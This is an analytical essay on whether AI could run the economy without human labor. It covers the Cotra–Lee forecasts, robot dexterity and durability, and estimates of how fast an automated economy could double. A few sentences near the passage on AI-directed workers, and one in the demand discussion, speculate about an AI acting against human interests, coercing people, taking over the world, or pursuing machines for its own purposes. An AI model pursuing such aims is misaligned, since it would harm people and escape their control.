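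The world economy already makes all its own parts, so its closure is complete as long as people do their share of the work. For self-maintaining AI, a part should count only if machines can make it without human labor at any step, from the mine to the finished product. That standard is hard to meet when a part takes many steps to make. If a part takes 100 steps and each has a 99 percent chance of needing no people, the chance that none of them needs people is 0.99^100, or 37 percent. For a part that takes 500 steps, it is less than 1 percent.

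## Judging whether and when AI and robots could replace these workers

No industry can yet make a pump or a chip without people at some step. AI would be self-sufficient in Ajeya Cotra's sense if it could make everything it depends on without people and keep multiplying. As she explained in Planned Obsolescence in January 2026, whether AI meets this definition depends on where it is already at work as well as on what it can do. Suppose AI could repair power plants by controlling robots, but people still did the repairs. If everyone died, the AI might not be able to build the robots and get them to the plants before the grid failed.

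Cotra sees this dependence on deployment as an advantage of her definition. She expects AI companies and chipmakers to automate their work as soon as AI can do it, because that would be faster and cheaper. She doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years. She also expects a period in which people still do a few tasks and nobody knows how hard those people would be to replace.

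### Removing people from a chip factory

In a later issue of Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes three thresholds on the way to full automation. They depend on how much an industry would produce if people could no longer do any of its work:

- Adequacy: output without people is above zero.
- Parity: output without people is higher than output without AI.
- Supremacy: output without people is higher than output with them.

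No major industry has reached adequacy. Farms have plenty of machines, but the machines would stop without people. The table uses invented figures to apply the thresholds to a chip factory that normally makes 100,000 wafers a month.

| Threshold reached | Wafers without people | Wafers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 30,000 |
| Adequacy | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Parity | 40,000 | 10,000 |
| Supremacy | 105,000 | 5,000 |

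To reach adequacy, machines would have to replace worn parts and correct faulty settings, even if slowly. Production in the first few hours after the staff left would not count, because it would rely on maintenance that people had just done. At parity, people would still be better at some tasks, perhaps at tracing unusual faults, but removing them would harm production less than removing the AI. At supremacy, people would only slow the factory down, much as a person now adds nothing to a strong chess program.

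A factory that depends on software as heavily as TSMC's might reach adequacy and parity at the same time. If it could make no wafers without that software, its output without AI would be zero, so any output without people would be higher.

A factory that had reached adequacy would still stop if people elsewhere no longer sent it chemicals and spare parts. Cotra therefore also applies the thresholds to AI production as a whole, including power plants and the makers of factory equipment. Even at that scale, adequacy might not be enough for self-sufficiency. Suppose AI ran on 10 million accelerators that lasted five years each, and factories normally made 8 million a year. The AI would need 2 million a year to replace the ones that wore out. If output without people were 10 percent of normal, or 800,000 a year, the stock would shrink. It could grow only if output stayed above 25 percent of normal.

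Cotra expects AI research to reach adequacy within a couple of years, if it has not already. Parity could follow about two years later and supremacy within another year. She thinks AI production would then catch up as companies installed AI in more places and built more robots.

### The two forecasts

In their June 2026 debate, Cotra and Lee gave very different dates for self-sufficient AI. Cotra thinks it is more likely than not within ten years and could well come sooner. In January, she said it might happen within five. Lee sees a less than 10 percent chance of it within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he sees a 10 to 20 percent chance that it never happens.

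Forecasters disagree more about physical work than about intelligence. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Cotra said AI will probably outperform the best human experts at all remote computer work in the early 2030s. She said such AI could use human labor to build robots for itself, and perhaps within a year or two could control enough of them to run chip factories and gather raw materials.

Lee has said he would not be surprised if AI had the necessary intelligence within ten years. But once the first robot prototype has all the physical abilities of a person, he expects it to take another 10 to 20 years to produce 100 million to a billion affordable, repairable ones.

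### Better control or better hands

Factories already make tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year, but few of the robots do useful work. Cotra thinks the main reason is poor control, as it was with self-driving cars. If so, better AI could make existing robots useful. Lee thinks the robots' bodies are also inadequate, especially their hands. To pick something up without crushing it, a person judges the right amount of force by touch.

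Robot control has improved quickly. Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* reports that OpenAI's Astra, a language model that was not designed for physical tasks, can teach itself to paint the Golden Gate Bridge when connected to a robot arm. Xiaomi's robot supplies nuts on a car production line, and its success rate rose from 90.2 percent in March 2026 to 98 percent in July, compared with about 99 percent for people, according to Chip.pl's *Robot awansował z praktykanta. Tylko jeden punkt dzieli robota Xiaomi od człowieka* (2026). These are Xiaomi's own figures, and the company did not disclose how often people had to step in. At one cycle every 76 seconds, the robot would still fail about eight times in an eight-hour shift.

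In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that robots cannot learn skilled handwork without touch. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, including about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Brooks describes an experiment in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. When researchers numbed her fingertips, she took four times as long.

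Figure and Tesla train their robots mainly on videos of people working, and videos do not record touch. Brooks points out that AI learned to recognize speech and images only after engineers had found good ways to record those signals and prepare them for a computer. Nobody has done the same for touch. He also writes that nobody has made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for industrial use. In 2025 he expected the first profitable use of humanoid robots with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away.

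The match experiment is weaker evidence than it seems, because the woman did light the match. She could still feel with the rest of her hand, which most robots cannot, but her success suggests that poor touch makes some work slow rather than impossible. Robots could also use other sensors in place of touch, as self-driving cars use lidar to make up for the limits of their cameras. Lee accepts that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks if engineers redesigned other machines to suit them, for example with bigger knobs.

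Ludovic Righetti, who runs a robotics lab at New York University, told the Hindustan Times that robot hands can be extremely dexterous but cannot match the sensitivity of human hands. That supports what Brooks says about touch, but not his view that no robot hand has shown much dexterity. Brooks has a commercial interest in the question, since his company makes wheeled warehouse robots and competes with humanoid makers for investment.

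### How long a robot lasts

Lee contrasts the human body, which can work for decades and heals small injuries by itself, with a robot that has to go back to the factory after a week because its elbow motor has worn out. Cotra asked whether people should extrapolate the trend if production of good robots doubled every year. Lee agreed that costs fall predictably as production grows, but he doesn't think reliability improves as predictably. Waymo's software handled 99 percent of cases correctly about ten years ago, but it was very hard to predict how long the remaining improvement would take.

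Without people, robots would have to repair one another. If a robot works U hours between failures and each repair takes R hours of robot work, the share of all robot work that goes to repairs is

R / U.

Robots that failed after every 168 hours of work and took 20 hours of robot work to repair would spend 12 percent of their working time on repairs. If they failed after every 24 hours, they would spend 83 percent. If a repair took more hours of work than a robot completed between failures, the robots could not keep up with repairs at all. The repair time has to include the work of making spare parts, so it could be much longer than the time a technician spends on a repair today.

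Robot makers publish few failure rates. Le Fil Robotique's *Un robot humanoïde parcourt 1,2 million de pas lors d'un test d'endurance* (2026) reports a claim by Figure's chief executive that one of the company's robots walked on a treadmill for nine days. The robot covered about 560 kilometers, but it drew power through a cable and did not have to handle anything. Reflex, another maker, wants the wires in its robots to survive at least 20 million bends, or about 231 days of continuous work at one bend a second.

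Factory trials are better evidence of whether robots can do useful work. Centrum.cz's *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi* describes a Figure robot that worked for over 1,250 hours in 11 months at a BMW plant in the United States. It loaded 90,000 sheet metal parts, always doing the same task in a carefully prepared area.

At the Chinese bearing maker ZhaoFeng, about a dozen robots handled more than 60,000 parts in a year with a success rate above 98 percent, according to City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In*. The article says the average time between failures met the required standard, but does not give the time. Each loading cycle takes 35 to 40 seconds, so one robot working nonstop could have handled that many parts in about four weeks. A year of such light use is poor evidence of how the robots would hold up in continuous work.

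Durability also determines whether a low-priced robot is cheap to use. The average price of Unitree's humanoid robots fell by 72 percent between 2023 and 2025, to 166,400 yuan, or about $23,000. A complete system for a factory costs more, at 2.2 million to 4.9 million Czech koruna (very roughly $100,000 to $230,000), according to a study cited by Centrum.cz.

A system that cost $150,000 and worked 6,000 hours a year for three years would cost about $8 an hour before repairs. ZhaoFeng's robots take about two and a half times as long per part as a skilled worker. At that pace, replacing an hour of human work would cost $21, or $300 if the system lasted only as long as the BMW trial. Lee's concern about durability is therefore well founded, and none of these trials resolves it.

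### Specialized machines and the last few percent

Lee expects most automation to come from specialized machines, with people doing whatever the machines cannot. A robot bolted to a factory floor is cheaper and more durable than one that walks, and a person can bring it parts. An owner might automate 95 to 99 percent of a job this way and hire people for the rest as production grew. Output could then increase greatly without the industry ever reaching adequacy.

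Cotra replies that general-purpose robots could take over many of the remaining tasks at about the same time. Early software needed a separate method for each task, such as arithmetic or chess. Language models later learned to write code, hold conversations and answer history questions at the same time because developers trained them on a very broad range of text. She expects robots to learn physical work in a similar way.

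Companies have so far adopted far more specialized machines than humanoid robots, and the specialized machines work faster. The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide* reports that companies installed about 542,000 ordinary industrial robots in 2024, while about 7,000 humanoid robots were sold for industrial and professional use in 2025. A fixed robot arm can finish a loading cycle in as little as 10 seconds, while a skilled worker at ZhaoFeng takes about 15. The humanoids are slower than both, but easier to adapt when a small factory often changes what it makes.

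Renault's plans also illustrate Lee's point. The carmaker has 11,000 industrial robots and wants to increase its number of humanoids from ten at the end of 2026 to 350 a year later, yet it considers human dexterity irreplaceable. City News Service expects humanoids to need at least eight more years before they can weld, paint or assemble wiring in car production. If so, robots would have little of Cotra's ten years left to learn rarer work, such as repairing a lithography machine.

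### Know-how that nobody has written down

Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Thousands of workers in Taiwan know things about particular machines that aren't in any textbook, such as which settings prevent a certain fault.

Cotra replies that companies could profit from automating these workers' jobs, so they would train AI on what the workers know before anyone disappeared. She adds that AI could become good enough at learning that it could work out missing knowledge from textbooks and experiments, doing the job badly at first and then improving.

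Companies have begun to collect this kind of knowledge in other industries. The San Francisco startup Asimov pays people to wear sensors while they work, and sometimes offers to cover an employee's entire salary if the work is interesting enough. The sensors could record habits that a worker would never think to write down. But they would miss much of what a technician feels by touch, and months of recording might not include a fault that occurs once in five years.

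Learning by experiment would be slow in a chip factory. An advanced wafer takes roughly three months to finish, so AI that relied on finished chips could test its changes only about four times a year. Measurements during production would allow faster learning, and AI could run many experiments at once. Lee's argument is strongest if people disappear before companies have automated the work, and much weaker if AI and engineers have run the factory together for years, as Cotra expects.

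### Whether profit would lead to full automation

A chip factory without staff would save on wages, but Lee doubts it would make chips much faster, because he thinks machines already do most of the routine work. Cotra answers that the main profit would come from building more factories, since chips are scarce and new factories in the United States have trouble finding trained staff. Lee agrees that more factories would be profitable, but suspects that a lack of expertise limits expansion more than a shortage of manual labor does.

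As at a data center, the difficulty of hiring workers is a stronger reason to automate the rarest tasks than the wages saved. But nobody profits from making the whole supply chain independent of people, so each company would stop automating once its own costs were as low as possible. Cotra answers that general-purpose robots would make even rare tasks cheap to automate, because the same robot could do many of them. AI companies could also take over suppliers that automated too slowly.

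Lee is cautious because delivery robots have spread more slowly than he expected. Six years before the debate, he saw some from a company called Starship that seemed to work well. The company has grown a great deal, but its robots are still not everywhere. He suspects that repairs and low profit margins held it back.

### Routes without humanoid robots

Cotra's forecast does not depend entirely on humanoid robots. She suggests that highly intelligent AI could direct laboratory research and develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. These machines would not need chip factories or mechanical hands.

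Lee accepts that very capable AI would probably find some such solution, but thinks it could take decades. Airplanes outperform birds in some ways, yet engineers cannot build a machine with a bird's energy efficiency and its ability to land on a branch. Machines made of steel and plastic may likewise never match the human hand, which repairs itself.

Bacteria copy themselves from common materials, so tiny self-copying machines are physically possible. How soon AI could design an artificial version depends on how quickly very intelligent systems can invent new technology, and the debaters disagree about that too. Robot shipments and factory trials aren't evidence either way, so slow progress in robotics would count against only part of Cotra's forecast.

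### People who work under AI direction

AI might need far fewer skilled people long before it could do without people altogether. Cotra imagines a thousand people wearing head cameras and following instructions from AI through earpieces. They would supply hands and a sense of touch, and the AI would supply the knowledge. Millions of robots would do most of the other physical work.

Lee thinks such an arrangement could become possible at least a decade before robots can affordably do everything people do. He does not believe a thousand people would be enough, because the remaining tasks are spread over so many places. He also hopes people would refuse to live this way.

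An AI that acted against human interests would have a serious weakness if it depended on people's willing help, unless it could coerce them. Cotra thinks AI might still take over the world while dependent on people, so weaker milestones may matter more for policy than full self-sufficiency.

AI instructions through an earpiece could greatly shorten training for simple repairs. A person told which cable to remove may not need the 12-week course that Oracle supports. Instructions would help less with work that requires practiced manual skill, such as welding, or work in which a mistake could kill the worker before the AI detected it. A good test would compare untrained people directed by AI with experienced technicians on the same repairs.

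### What would change their minds

Cotra and Lee largely agree on what to watch over the next two to three years:

| Measurement | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Number of humanoid robots made | Lee would take a rapid rise as a sign that he is wrong, even if the robots were not very good |
| Cost and ease of repair | Faster progress than Lee expects would shorten his forecast |
| Quality of robot hands | Cotra wants to know whether anyone could build a great hand for $100 million, or whether nobody knows how |
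| Ability to handle small disturbances | No improvement would lengthen Cotra's forecast for robots |
| Share of work at TSMC, power plants and other suppliers that people still do | Cotra would expect slower progress if this did not fall |

Lee would not take a fall in the last measurement, by itself, as a sign of approaching self-sufficiency. If specialized robots spread quickly but few humanoids did, he would conclude that people still had an essential role.

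The number of humanoid robots is rising fast, although the counts differ. Fortune (2026) cites a count of more than 13,000 shipped in 2025. For the first half of 2026, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists estimates of 19,100 and more than 22,000 worldwide, while a Chinese industry group claims over 30,000 for Chinese makers alone. Even by the lowest of these figures, which TechNode (2026) also gives, shipments nearly quadrupled from about 5,100 a year earlier. By the end of September, the total for the year had passed 38,000, according to Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026).

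If the growth continued, production could reach the scale Lee has in mind not long after Cotra's ten years. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) forecasts shipments of more than 510,000 robots in 2030. If shipments then doubled every year, the total ever made would pass 100 million in 2037 and a billion in 2040. Makers would have to ship about 65 million robots in 2037, close to the number of passenger cars the world makes in a year. Many of the older robots would have worn out by then.

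Most of today's robots do little to replace workers. The Hindustan Times cites an estimate by Counterpoint Research that more than 60 percent of shipments in the first half of 2026 were for entertainment, data collection or research. TechNode reports that industrial and commercial uses made up more than 70 percent. Both figures can be right only if "commercial" includes uses such as paid entertainment. Vedomosti describes the robots' work in factories and warehouses as mostly experimental.

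No one seems to have independently counted the hours that humanoids work in factories without remote operators. The International Federation of Robotics counts only robots that operate autonomously, so its figure of 7,000 humanoids sold for professional use in 2025 is an upper limit on how many of that year's sales could be doing this work. Many of them went to research institutions or to companies collecting training data, and carmakers had at most a few dozen in each plant.

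By Lee's test, the rise in shipments is evidence against his forecast. That evidence will be much stronger if owners start buying humanoids for ordinary jobs and publish how often the robots break down.

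## Calculating how fast an AI economy could grow without human labor

If robots and AI could do every job in mines, factories and power plants, the growth of those industries would depend on how quickly machines could make more machines and how quickly the old ones wore out. An analyst can estimate that growth rate without knowing when robots will be able to do all those jobs.

### Growth after replacing worn-out machines

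Economists use the word capital for machines, buildings and other equipment that lasts for years. The stock of capital grows at this rate:

net growth = share of output reinvested × new capital made per unit of capital − share worn out each year.

Suppose each dollar's worth of capital can make 90 cents' worth of new capital a year, and a fifth of the capital wears out each year. If all output goes into expansion, the net growth rate is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 per year. The doubling time is 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by the growth rate, or about a year. If half of the output goes to other uses, such as food and housing, the net growth rate falls to 0.45 − 0.2 = 0.25 and doubling takes almost three years. Halving reinvestment nearly triples the doubling time because capital still wears out at the same rate.

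A rate of a fifth a year means an average life of five years, the same as for the example cluster's hardware. The table shows the doubling time for other lifetimes.

| Average life | All output reinvested | Half reinvested |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 0.9 years | 2.0 years |
| 5 years | 1.0 years | 2.8 years |
| 3 years | 1.2 years | 5.9 years |
| 2 years | 1.7 years | Never (the stock shrinks) |

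Equipment that wears out quickly slows growth only a little when all output is used to build more, but it can stop growth altogether when people or armies use much of the output.

The formula assumes that old and new machines are equally likely to fail. If every machine lasted exactly five years, a fast-growing stock would consist mostly of new machines, and only about 1 percent would wear out in a year. The stock would then double in about nine months. Early failures, like those of the robots in the previous section, therefore slow growth much more than machines wearing out after five years.

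### Binder's estimate

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, applies the same idea to the whole US economy. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organization Coefficient Giving, assumes that AI can do all the thinking that people do at work and can therefore also control robots. He assumes no other new technology. The calculation, which he explains in the series *The AI Industrial Explosion*, has four steps:

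1. He starts with the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which cover 402 industries. One entry, for example, gives the dollars' worth of steel in each dollar's worth of cars. (The technical version uses 398 of the industries.)
2. He adds the equipment and buildings that each industry needs, and how fast they wear out. Equipment typically loses 10 to 20 percent of its value a year, and structures 2 to 4 percent.
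3. He replaces all workers with machines. A $30,000 robot working around the clock does the physical work of about four people. A server that costs $425,000, including its share of the data center, does the thinking of about 130.
4. He calculates which mix of industries would grow fastest if all output went back into production.

For the last step, he uses a method developed by the mathematician John von Neumann. In the growing economy, every product has to satisfy

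yearly output = amount used up in production + replacements for worn-out capital + growth rate × existing capital of that kind,

with the same growth rate for all products. *Typical properties of optimal growth in the Von Neumann expanding model* describes the aim as finding the highest constant rate that is feasible. With only one product, the equation turns into the net growth formula above.

How fast an economy can grow depends on how its capital is divided between industries. In an invented economy with two industries, machine factories need 50 cents of capital and 25 cents of electricity for each dollar of machines they make in a year. Power plants need $2 of capital for each dollar of electricity they produce in a year. All capital consists of machines, and a tenth of it wears out each year. With $500 billion in factories and $500 billion in power plants, the factories make $1 trillion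 of machines a year and use all the electricity. Replacing worn-out machines takes $100 billion of that output, so the capital stock grows by 90 percent a year. No other division of capital gives faster growth, because either the factories would lack power or some power plants would stand idle.

The following results for the real economy assume that factories run around the clock except during maintenance. Each row also includes the costs from the rows above it.

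| What Binder adds | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (labor is free) | 0.85 | 0.8 years |
| Cost of robots and computing | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
| Mining needs twice as much capital | 0.70 | 1.0 years |
| Delivery and construction delays | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
| People consume part of the output | 0.32 | 2.2 years |

With today's working hours, output in the row with delays would double in 1.5 years. Binder's summary that output would double about every year, or in well under two years with delays, therefore fits his calculations as long as the owners reinvest nearly everything. Results are similar for other industrial countries, where doubling times with free labor and today's working hours range from about 1.0 years in France to 1.8 in Germany.

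Binder also writes that an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months. He gets this by halving the net growth rate, so "half" must mean half of what is left after replacing worn-out capital. If owners instead reinvested half of all output and paid for replacements from that half, growth would be slower. In the example with 0.9 and 0.2, doubling takes 2.0 years under the first definition and 2.8 years under the second.

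The cost of robots has little effect on how fast the economy grows. In Binder's fastest-growing mix, robot manufacturing makes up 1.4 percent of output and data centers 0.5 percent, compared with 19.5 percent for construction and 17.1 percent for machinery. If robots and computing both cost ten times as much, the economy would still double in 1.5 years, before accounting for mining costs and delays.

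Even that pessimistic case assumes robots cheaper than those in current factory trials. The $150,000 system in the previous section's example works longer hours than a skilled worker but more slowly, so it replaces about 1.2 people. That is $125,000 per worker replaced, about 17 times Binder's figure of $7,500. Computing needs are even less certain, since the estimate he uses for matching a human brain has a plausible range of four orders of magnitude.

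Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* considers ways to grow faster without new technology and estimates doubling times of four to eight months. Factories without people would need no offices. They could also go back to older methods, such as those of a 1947 steel mill, which needed more workers but less machinery. Less durable machines could also speed up growth if they took less to make. If a machine lasted three years instead of five but took 30 percent less to make, the 0.9 in the formula would rise to 1.29, and net growth from 0.7 to 0.95.

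Construction delays limit these gains. If new capital takes d years to come into use and nothing wears out, the growth rate g satisfies

g = m × e^(−g × d),

where m is the new capital made per unit of capital. With a delay of one year, m = 0.9 gives a growth rate of 0.53. Doubling m to 1.8 raises it only to 0.80.

### The slow start from today's economy

Today's economy makes far fewer machines than it would with the fastest-growing mix of industries. In the invented two-industry economy, suppose the factories start with $100 billion of the capital and the power plants with $900 billion. The factories can make only $200 billion of machines in the first year, and half of those replace worn-out ones. Growth therefore starts at 10 percent a year instead of 90 and speeds up as the new machines go into building more factories.

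Part 2 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates this transition for the United States. Machinery is now about 1 percent of US output and would have to reach 17 percent. Binder measures progress by electricity and other utilities, because everything needs energy and power plants take a lot of capital to build.

| Size of utilities output | Today's working hours | Around the clock |
|---|---|---|
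| 2 times today's | 4.3 years | 2.4 years |
| 4 times today's | 6.2 years | 3.8 years |
| 8 times today's | 7.7 years | 4.9 years |

These times assume no construction delays and that people's consumption stays at today's level. If owners reinvest at most half of output and new capital takes six months to come into use, the first doubling takes 4.3 years even with round-the-clock operation, and the second takes another 2.3 years.

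Binder counts time only from when AI and robots can do all the work, and assumes that a single planner then chooses the best investments. Real investors would disagree and make mistakes, which would add time. But the growth could also take less time, because companies might build many of the factories before automation is complete.

### Forethought's estimates

In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which it calls a rough research note, the research group Forethought expects growth to begin before robots can replace people. AI would first direct human workers, as in Cotra's example of people with earpieces. Forethought estimates that this could raise physical output about tenfold: twofold from better workers, threefold from better-run companies and twofold from office workers moving into manual jobs.

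The tenfold figure seems too high. A factory that now runs 40 hours a week could make at most 4.2 times as much by running all 168, unless it got more or faster machines. Office workers could double the manual workforce by joining it only where they are at least as numerous as manual workers, which is not true of the world as a whole. Binder's data also suggest a smaller gain from better management. In a typical US manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile makes about 50 percent more from the same inputs than the average plant, and he attributes only about a third of the differences between plants to management, research, computing and education.

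Once robots can make more robots, Forethought expects their number to double in about a year. One of its two methods divides the $5.4 trillion of capital in US manufacturing by the $2.6 trillion of value the sector adds each year, which gives about two years. Forethought shortens this to one year or less because AI would manage the machines better. Its note gives both dollar figures in billions, which must be a mistake.

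The other method is to calculate how long a robot takes to earn back its price. A robot that does six times the work of someone who earns $40,000 a year produces $240,000 worth of work a year, so a $100,000 robot pays for itself in five months. Forethought then includes the cost of new factories, which lengthens the doubling time to one or two years, and accounts for cheaper AI engineering, which shortens it to about one year. Forethought concludes that the first doublings would probably take a few years.

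*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes a similar calculation, using a return of $250,000 a year per robot, and concludes that the robot population could double in months. It adds that outside investors could make growth even faster. Binder's robot would earn back its price in six weeks at $30 an hour, but the economy he models takes about a year to double because each new robot also needs factories, power plants and materials to work with. A robot's payback time is therefore a poor estimate of the economy's doubling time. It also depends on today's wages, which would fall if robots became plentiful.

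Forethought expects growth to accelerate as robots become cheaper to make, with the growth rate doubling after every one to five doublings of the robot population. If the growth rate doubled after every three, and the first three doublings took a year each, the next three would take six months each and the three after that three months each. Forethought thinks doubling times could eventually fall to days or weeks, since fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. These animals show that fast reproduction is physically possible, but a robot population would also have to manufacture computer chips to reproduce, which animals don't.

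### Objections to the doubling times

Readers of *The AI Industrial Explosion* raised several objections, and Binder answered some of them. One reader expects chip production to limit growth because the industry is very complex and has long lead times. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital the economy needs, so the economy could afford to spend far more on them. But he had not studied the question in detail, and he accepted that a bottleneck within a larger industry might not show up in his tables.

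The tables can hide a bottleneck of this kind because they record average purchases and don't show that ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. If ASML's output could grow by only 30 percent a year, growth in the supply of the most advanced chips would eventually slow to about that rate, however much chipmakers were willing to pay. Another reader suggested that older types of chip would be easier to make in large numbers. They could relieve the shortage if robots can run on them.

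Energy is a more serious weakness in the estimate. Binder calculates that oil would largely run out by the time the economy had built four times its present capital, and that burning enough coal to replace it would be catastrophic for the climate. With solar power and four hours of battery storage, the growth rate falls from 0.79 to 0.45, which means a doubling time of 1.5 years, not counting construction delays. One reader objected that four hours of storage is far too little for a reliable supply, and Binder agreed. An economy without fossil fuels would therefore more plausibly double in about two years than in one.

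Another reader asked who would buy all the output. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical production, which is enough demand for production to double at least three times. After that, competing countries might want weapons and factories. If AI controlled the economy and wanted more machines for its own purposes, growth would not depend on human customers.

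None of these answers shows that fast growth is likely. Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026) is an interview with Binder. A person who reposted it on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that Binder's analyses show such growth is possible but give very little evidence about how probable it is. Binder accepts that forecasts of slow growth may be right if full automation never happens.

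### If one task in 20 still needs people

A simple formula shows how a few human tasks can limit a highly automated economy:

Y = 1 / (0.95/K + 0.05/L).

Y is output, K is the number of machines, and L is the amount of human labor in the tasks that only people can do. All three start at 1. If L stays at 1, the equation is Amdahl's law applied to a whole economy. Ten times as many machines then raise output 6.9-fold, and no number of machines can raise it more than twentyfold.

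Binder also gets a factor of 20, but by different reasoning. If people still have to do one task in 20, automation frees the workers who did the other 19. They can all move to the remaining task, so production can grow twentyfold before it runs short of labor.

The table combines the two ideas. The last column assumes that machines and people always work in fixed proportions, as in Binder's input-output tables.

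| Labor in the remaining tasks | Output with 20 times the machines | Output with 100 times the machines | Highest possible output | Highest output with fixed proportions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 10.3 | 16.8 | 20 | 1 |
| 5 times as much | 17.4 | 51.3 | 100 | 5 |
| 20 times as much | 20.0 | 83.3 | 400 | 20 |

With fixed proportions, output cannot grow unless freed workers move to the remaining work, so Binder's twentyfold growth depends entirely on how many of them can do that work.

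### Moving and retraining the freed workers

Lee argues that the remaining work is scattered over many places, which suggests that fewer workers could move than Binder assumes. In his debate with Cotra, he gives examples such as climbing telephone poles to replace fiber-optic cables and moving through crawl spaces to connect them. He thinks tens of millions of people would be needed even if AI made all the decisions.

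When people still do 5 percent of the work, the number of workers needed depends heavily on whether that work makes up whole jobs or a small part of every job. If 20 workers in one factory each have 5 percent of their work left, one person can do all of it and the other 19 can leave. But at 20 remote sites with one worker each, nobody can leave, because every site still needs someone for a few minutes a day.

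In general, the existing workforce can handle the remaining work for an economy that is

share of time workers are busy ÷ share of work that needs people

times as large. If workers were always busy, this would be 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20. If travel and waiting left them busy a quarter of the time, it would be 5, and at 5 percent it would be 1.

Scattered work is less limiting if the economy grows by enlarging its sites. A mine with 20 times as many machines would keep its repair worker busier without needing another person there. Remote control could also help. Binder notes that people have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s. If AI could not control a robot well enough for some task, an operator in another country might control it instead, and one operator could serve many sites. But remote control would not help where the robot's hands were the problem, as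 Lee thinks they often would be.

Retraining also takes time. If the economy doubled every year, output would grow by 17 percent during a 12-week course for data center technicians and 16-fold during a four-year electrician's apprenticeship. Binder's slower start does not solve this problem, because construction has to expand before the rest of the economy can. Construction makes up 4.7 percent of US output now and would make up 19.5 percent in his fastest-growing mix. An apprentice who started on the day automation was complete would qualify around the time energy output doubled.

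Binder expects that by the time the economy has grown twentyfold, people or AI will probably have found ways to automate the remaining tasks. If he is right, the shortage of workers would be temporary. But if the last tasks are the hardest to automate, as they have been for self-driving cars, growth could slow well before then.

The argument about freed workers also requires that people still exist and are willing to help. If people disappeared, L in the formula would fall to zero, and so would output. An economy that needs people for one task in 20 may grow very fast, but it is not self-sufficient in Cotra's sense.

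### What economists assume about substitution

Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily machines can replace people. When it is zero, production needs machines and people in fixed proportions. When it is one or higher, enough machines can make up for any shortage of labor. The formula with weights of 0.95 and 0.05 has an elasticity of 0.5. The next table keeps those weights and holds human labor constant.

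| Elasticity of substitution | Output with 10 times the machines | Output with 100 times the machines | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 1 | 8.9 | 79.4 | None |

Jones and Tonetti, in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use an elasticity of substitution between tasks below one, so the tasks that machines do badly limit total output. In their forecast, automation speeds up growth, but output is only 4 percent higher in 2040 and 19 percent higher in 2060 than it would otherwise have been. They describe the paper as very preliminary, mainly because they used ChatGPT to estimate how fast automation is advancing. Their figures are of little use for predicting what would happen if AI took over most work within a few years.

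Jones and Tonetti's historical results even support part of Binder's case. They calculate that 87 percent of US private-sector productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened if machines had improved but never taken over new tasks. AI that took over many tasks quickly could therefore raise growth a great deal, even though better machines for the same tasks would not.

Other models also treat tasks as poor substitutes for one another. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) shows that growth can stay steady while the automated share of tasks approaches 100 percent, because the remaining human tasks hold it back. With full automation, growth can keep accelerating. Epoch AI's GATE model (2025) makes a similar assumption about substitution, but the share of tasks that AI can do rises as companies invest in computing.

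Forecasts of explosive growth assume complete or nearly complete automation. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, review models in which machines can do essentially all work, and find that automating production alone would raise the growth rate dramatically. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, examine whether growth could speed up about tenfold. They consider nine counterarguments, including production bottlenecks and regulation, and do not find them decisive. Cold Takes' *Weak point in most important century* accepts that automating almost everything could have very different effects from automating everything. For explosive growth, the tasks left to people would have to be few and limited.

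Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks economists and AI optimists disagree largely because economists see bottlenecks as a serious limit on growth. The two groups also measure different things. Binder counts physical production and deliberately does not estimate gross domestic product (GDP), which includes services such as childcare. If people kept doing childcare while robots made everything else, the number of factories could double every year while GDP grew much more slowly.
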